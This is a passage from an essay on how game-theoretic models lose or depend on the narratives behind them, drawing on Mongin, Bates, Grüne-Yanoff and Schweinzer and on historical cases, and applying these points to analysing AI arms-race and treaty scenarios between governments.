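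| A's view of the game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this table B does better by racing whatever A does, so A expects B to race and races too. If B has the same mistaken belief about A, it also races. A story in which both countries hold back passes the Nash check in their actual game, but with these beliefs both would race. This is the "perceptual dilemma" that Plous thought lay behind the nuclear arms race.

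The mistake can also last a long time, because each country sees its rival racing, as it expected. Neither gets any evidence against its belief unless the other visibly holds back, at some risk to itself.

A hypergame can represent a player who is sure and wrong, or unaware that an option exists. An ordinary game with hidden information can't easily do this, because its players, though uncertain, normally agree on what the possibilities are. Bennett and Malcolm Dando used a hypergame to study the fall of France in 1940. French commanders did not take seriously the possibility that the main German attack would come through the Ardennes forest, so the game as they saw it did not include the attack that defeated them.

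Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information about AGI and judge it in the same way, and they list these assumptions as separate limitations of their model. Sharing intelligence would help with differences in information but might not help with differences in judgment, since two governments can read the same safety report and disagree about the danger.

### Preferences that change

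Game theorists usually fix the players' preferences at the start. Quack and Herfeld's *The Role of Narratives in Transferring Rational Choice Models into Political Science* describes this as one of the obstacles the political scientist William Riker faced in the early 1960s, when he tried to apply many-player game theory to political coalitions.

Levi's study of conscription shows what a game can leave out. In the nineteenth century, several countries stopped letting men buy their way out of military service. As Mongin summarises her explanation, armies and governments wanted more troops, and legislatures' preferences changed too. The middle class, which held the balance of power, moved away from the traditional elites and allied itself with the workers, and people came to care more about equality. A game that kept the legislature's original preferences might show the old system as stable,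 and so leave out the change Levi wanted to explain.

Fear could have a similar effect on an AI treaty. Suppose two governments each most want to race alone, until a serious accident makes both prefer mutual restraint. The treaty fails the check with the old payoffs and passes with the new ones. But fear can fade. If each government has a 5 percent chance every year of returning to its old preferences, the chance that neither has done so after ten years is only about 36 percent. A check that uses the payoffs from the year of signing would miss this risk.

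An analyst can model fading fear with chance nodes, as with elections, but a move that changes what another player wants is harder to model. A government might say in peacetime that it would back down if a rival sabotaged its AI project. If the sabotage then killed 200 engineers, the same government might want revenge more than it feared a war. A rival that relied on the peacetime statement would be wrong about the government's payoffs. The analyst therefore has to base the payoffs for retaliation on what the government would want after the attack.

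*The roles of stories in applying game theory* (Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer, 2008) discusses a more general version of this problem. The philosopher Francesco Guala argued that standard game theory can't represent reciprocity, because players who return favours and injuries value outcomes differently depending on what others have done. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer reply that this criticism applies to particular models, which may describe a situation badly, and not to the mathematical theory, which doesn't describe the world. That may answer the criticism of the theory, but it doesn't help an analyst whose model leaves out reciprocity.

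Persuasion has the same effect without violence. In most games, talking can give a player information or help players coordinate, but it can't make anyone care about something new. If a scenario's treaty depends on a scientist convincing a president that future generations matter, the game has to treat the president's new preferences as given, so it can't test the most important event in the story.

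### Norms and precedent

A payoff table also leaves out the history that helps players choose among several equilibria. Suppose that during a crisis two governments have an hour to limit their AI training runs and no time to negotiate. They can choose from ten sensible limits. Each gets 3 if they choose the same one and nothing if they choose different ones. Either government can instead keep racing, for a payoff of 2.

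Matching on any of the ten limits is an equilibrium, and nothing in the table favors one limit over another. If each government expects the other to pick at random, choosing a limit yields only 0.3 on average, so both race. But if both countries already have a law that uses one of the ten limits, each can expect the other to choose it, and both get 3, even though the payoff table is unchanged.

Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer borrow an example from a textbook, in which two saboteurs parachute into enemy territory, lose each other on the way down and have to meet. A table of all the possible meeting places doesn't help them, but their map does, because it shows a bridge, which is an obvious place to meet. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point.

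Regular behaviour may not reveal whether there is a norm. Hédoin (2017), in *History, Analytic Narratives and the Rules-in-Equilibrium View of Institutions*, points out that people who always make the same choice by luck are not following a convention, because a convention also requires them to expect that choice from one another. Suppose two AI companies never publish their model weights. If each is only protecting its own profits, one could start publishing without affecting the other. If each keeps its weights secret because it expects the other to, the first publication could end the practice. The two cases look the same in a table that records only what the companies do.

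### What the story does for the game

Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer argue that the story is part of a game model, along with the formal structure (the table or tree). The story connects the structure to a situation. They treat the mathematical theory as separate from the model. The theory supplies the parts for building structures and a choice of rules for solving a game, called solution concepts, such as Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection.

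Without a story, a game's structure isn't about anything. Two mathematicians at RAND devised the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma for an experiment that didn't mention prisoners. Albert Tucker, one of Nash's professors, saw the payoffs on a blackboard and made up the story that gave the game its name.

Usually the story comes first, and turning it into a game changes it. The stag hunt comes from a passage by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters needs every member to stay at his post, but any of them will run off after a passing hare. A standard textbook says it only needs to "fill in a few details" to make this a game. Its version has two hunters who choose at the same time. Each gets 2 if they catch a stag together, 1 for a hare and 0 for hunting a stag alone.

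Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer think that turning a story into a game does more than fill in details. The textbook version of Rousseau's stag hunt states that half a stag is better than a hare, which Rousseau only implied. It leaves out the hunters' reputations, their moral scruples and any later hunts. It also changes the facts by reducing the party to two.

The number of hunters matters a great deal. With two, a hunter should stay at his post if he thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that the other will. With ten who decide independently, and prey large enough to give each of them 2, a hunter should stay only if he thinks each of the other nine is more than 93 percent likely to stay. A treaty that looks safe in a game between two countries could therefore easily fail among ten.

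Their most original claim is that the story also guides the choice of solution concept. The simplest concept rules out any strategy that does worse than some other strategy no matter what the other players do. It requires players to understand only their own options and payoffs. A stronger version repeats this process, and each player has to work out what the others will rule out. In one of their tables this takes four rounds, and by the end a player has to reason about what its opponent knows about its own reasoning. Two governments with decades of diplomatic contact might manage this, but a company dealing with an AI system that finished training last month has much less reason to expect it.

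The economist David Kreps suggested that a Nash equilibrium is a good prediction only if the game has a way to play that seems obvious to everyone. If a scenario has several equilibria and no history that points to one of them, the players may aim for different ones and fail to reach any.

Backward induction can fail to predict what people do even when everyone understands it. Selten's chain-store game has one large retailer with branches in many towns, and a possible competitor in each. Backward induction implies that the retailer never starts a price war, for the same reason that a treaty with a known last year fails from the start. Selten accepted the logic but said that in the retailer's position he would fight the early competitors to frighten off the rest, and that he had met nobody who would do otherwise. A scenario in which America punishes small treaty breaches to build a reputation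 may fail a check by backward induction, even though real governments would probably behave that way.

I think Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer are right that an analyst needs the story to choose a test, but some of what they assign to the story can go into the game's structure. For example, if competitors think there is a small chance that the retailer enjoys price wars, it can be rational for the retailer to fight early, even by strict game theory. The analyst can then use the story to see what the first game tree was missing.

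If the analyst throws the story away once the table is drawn, nobody can make such corrections or tell how likely an equilibrium is. The same stag hunt table might describe two countries that have kept arms treaties with each other for 20 years, or two companies whose founders have repeatedly broken their promises to each other. In both cases, restraint is the better choice only if a player is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will show restraint too, and the analyst needs the story to judge whether the player has any reason to be that confident.

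An analyst who relies on the story to choose a solution concept can make a favourite scenario pass by choosing after seeing the results. The same risk applies to payoffs, so the analyst should fix both in advance.

### The dispute over analytic narratives

Historians and social scientists have argued for decades about whether games based on stories explain anything. In *Rational Choice History*, a review of the 1998 book *Analytic Narratives*, Elster (2000) called the book a case of excessive ambition. Hédoin quotes his main objection, that much work of this kind is "a combination of just-so stories and functionalist explanation". A scholar builds a model in which people's behaviour serves their interests, finds that it matches what they did, and concludes that they acted to serve those interests. Elster said the match might be a coincidence without evidence of what they intended.

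The economic historian Gregory Clark made a related complaint in his 2007 review of Greif's later book on institutions. *Is Game Theory of Any Value for the Historical Analysis of Institutions?*, a blog post, quotes the review at length. Greif had concluded that self-interest alone leaves too many possible equilibria, so he added norms, beliefs and concern for other people's esteem. Clark objected that nobody can observe these directly, and that a theory with so many adjustable parts can fit any outcome and so predicts nothing. His example was the Yanomamo, an Amazonian people whose men regularly raided other groups. Something obviously kept the raids going, and in Clark's view calling this an equilibrium adds nothing.

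Bates and colleagues had already conceded part of this in a reply to three other critics. They described analytic narratives as an approach and not yet a method, and admitted that none of their chapters went far in showing how to apply its model to other events. But they thought that a model makes a story easier to criticise, because readers can see its main causes. They also proposed rejecting a model as wrong if its author has to keep appealing to forces outside it to explain what happened.

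Hédoin answers Elster and Clark more directly. He argues that explaining what people do requires attributing beliefs and desires to them, which we all do every day. Even an economist who uses only prices and laws has to assume something about what motivates people. Historical detail then narrows down which beliefs are plausible.

This reply shows that analysts can't avoid attributing beliefs, but not that they attribute the right ones. Clark's objection is also stronger for AI scenarios than for medieval Genoa, because a historian may find a letter that contradicts the model, whereas the author of a scenario invents both the events and the beliefs behind them. The best available substitute for such documents is to use beliefs that real officials and companies have expressed, and to say what evidence would show that those beliefs had changed.

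### Napoleon without Grouchy

Mongin takes a position between the critics and the defenders, and finds that the models rarely explain events by deduction alone. Many games have several equilibria, and players could have many different preferences. Greif's game with the podestà has seven outcomes, which a player could rank in 5,040 ways, even without ties. The analyst therefore has to use the narrative to help choose the equilibrium and the preferences. To avoid circularity, this choice should rest on facts other than the ones the model is meant to explain.

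His own study of the Waterloo campaign shows what a game can add and what it leaves out. On 16 June 1815 Napoleon defeated the Prussians under Blücher at Ligny. The next day he sent Marshal Grouchy after them with a large part of his army, and on 18 June he fought Wellington at Waterloo without those troops. The Prussians arrived during the battle, Grouchy didn't, and Napoleon lost. Why had Napoleon divided his army?

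Mongin's game has two players, Napoleon and Blücher, with exactly opposed interests. Napoleon can keep his army together, send Grouchy to pursue the Prussians, or send him to stand between the Prussians and Wellington. Blücher can retreat to Germany or try to join Wellington. Napoleon doesn't know how badly the Prussians have suffered, and neither side can be sure who would win a battle. For suitable payoffs and probabilities, the game has a single equilibrium, in which Napoleon sends Grouchy between the two enemy armies and Blücher tries to join Wellington.

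On Mongin's account, dividing the army was a reasonable gamble that went wrong, partly through bad luck and partly because Grouchy may have misunderstood the plan. The game also helps fill a gap in the evidence, since historians can't be sure what Napoleon ordered Grouchy to do. Mongin uses Napoleon's whole career as a bold and usually lucky gambler to judge how much risk he would accept.

But Grouchy is not a player. Mongin himself calls this omission somewhat shocking and explains it by technical convenience. It could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Napoleon has a 50 percent chance of winning if he keeps his army together, 65 percent if he divides it and Grouchy carries out the plan, and 30 percent if he divides it and Grouchy misunderstands. Dividing the army is then the better choice only if the chance of a misunderstanding is below about 43 percent, which depends on how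 clear Napoleon's orders were. Whether he chose well also depends on how well he knew his marshal. AI scenarios have many people in Grouchy's position, such as inspectors, engineers, and military commanders who have to interpret a president's order.

A game can also include a choice that the players didn't really have. The political scientist Frank Zagare modeled several European crises with versions of one three-player game, in which a threatened country can abandon its defender and side with the challenger. Mongin finds this plausible for the crises of 1879 and 1906 but not for July 1914, when it would have been extraordinary for France to side with Germany against Britain. This is a good reason to follow the advice of Bates and colleagues, who warn against using ready-made games such as the prisoner's dilemma unless they clearly improve the explanation.

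Mongin (2016), in *What Are Analytic Narratives?*, concludes that game-theoretic models are most useful for filling gaps that ordinary narratives reveal. For an AI scenario, that suggests modelling the decision that seems hardest to believe and leaving the rest as prose.

### RAND's list of limitations

Abraham and colleagues are unusually open about what their model leaves out, including private companies, other countries, unequal payoffs, hidden information, and governments that don't act at the same time. They also note that America may be focusing on the most advanced AI systems while China focuses on spreading AI through its economy, whereas their model combines the benefits of both.

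That last simplification can change the result. In the earlier example, coming first was worth 10, coming second was worth 2, and both countries raced despite a shared danger of 1. But a country that is good at spreading technology might get more than 2 from coming second. If both countries could get more than 5, the gain from racing would fall below 1, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt.

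The list leaves out other losses. It mentions that government decisions are complex, but only to explain why countries might move at different times, and it doesn't cover disagreement among officials. Abraham and colleagues consider that accidents might cause a public backlash that slows a racing country, but not that an accident might change what its government wants. They also omit precedent, which could determine which of the two equilibria in their stag hunt the countries reach. A published list of limitations is a good start, but readers should also ask which items would reverse the conclusion and what is missing.

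### What a story hides

A story has a weakness too, because it can carry the reader past a decision without explaining why anyone made it.

Bates and colleagues complain that historians of the Democrats' blunder in 1854 describe secret late-night meetings but never ask why the party's leaders gave in, so drama takes the place of explanation. The same can happen in a scenario where two presidents finally shake hands at a tense summit. The scene feels natural because the reader has been hoping for it, and a bad decision can feel natural for the same reason. To turn the scenario into a game tree, the author has to say what each president would have gained by leaving without a deal.

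A game can also show that two characters' actions make sense together only under certain conditions. In 1687 King James II of England tried to reshape Parliament in his favour, and in 1688 the country's elite rose against him. The revolution required an uncertain outcome because, as Bates and colleagues point out, James wouldn't have tried if he had been certain of losing his throne, and the elite wouldn't have revolted if it had been certain of defeat.

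Suppose James expected a revolt with a 30 percent chance of success, valued a tame Parliament at 5 and valued losing his throne at −10. His plan was worth 0.5 on average, so he went ahead. The elite would have revolted at the same odds if it valued victory at more than about 2.3 times the loss from defeat. These numbers are invented, but neither side had to be foolish to act as it did. If one country provokes another into a war in a scenario, the same calculation gives the odds both governments must have believed in.

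The economist Robert Aumann, whom Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer quote, compared mathematical models to a material that resists the artist and so forces the artist to decide exactly what to express. Having to make that decision may justify the effort for a scenario's author, even if the finished game convinces nobody.

### Limiting the loss

The most useful precaution is to build several small games for one story rather than one large one, each changing a feature that could plausibly reverse the result. For a treaty, one game might have two countries as players, another might split one country into a president and a legislature, and a third might give each government a mistaken view of the other. If the treaty holds in all of them, leaving those features out probably doesn't matter much. If it fails only when the legislature is a separate player, the legislature's role in the story needs more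 work.

The analyst should report this kind of sensitivity alongside the usual thresholds for payoffs and probabilities. Changing a payoff from 3 to 4 doesn't test whether the game has the right players. A reader learns more from a short statement such as "the treaty holds unless either government mistakes its rival's preferences" than from a long table of payoffs.

After solving the games, the analyst should go back to the text and look for anything the games can't explain. Bates did this in a study of the International Coffee Organization, which kept coffee prices up by limiting exports between 1962 and 1989. He began with a model of a market with a few large sellers. But as Mongin recounts, Brazil and Colombia failed to organise the other producers until the United States, which bought coffee, supported them. The two countries won over the State Department by warning of communism, and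 some large American coffee companies backed their lobbying. A game between sellers couldn't explain why a buyer would help to raise prices, so Bates moved to a model that included politics.

A scenario's author can also change the text. If a solved game shows that a treaty depends on how one side would have responded to a breach, the next draft should include that planned response and show how the other side learned of it. In the OpenBrain committee example, the author would need to add who set the order of the votes and what that person wanted.
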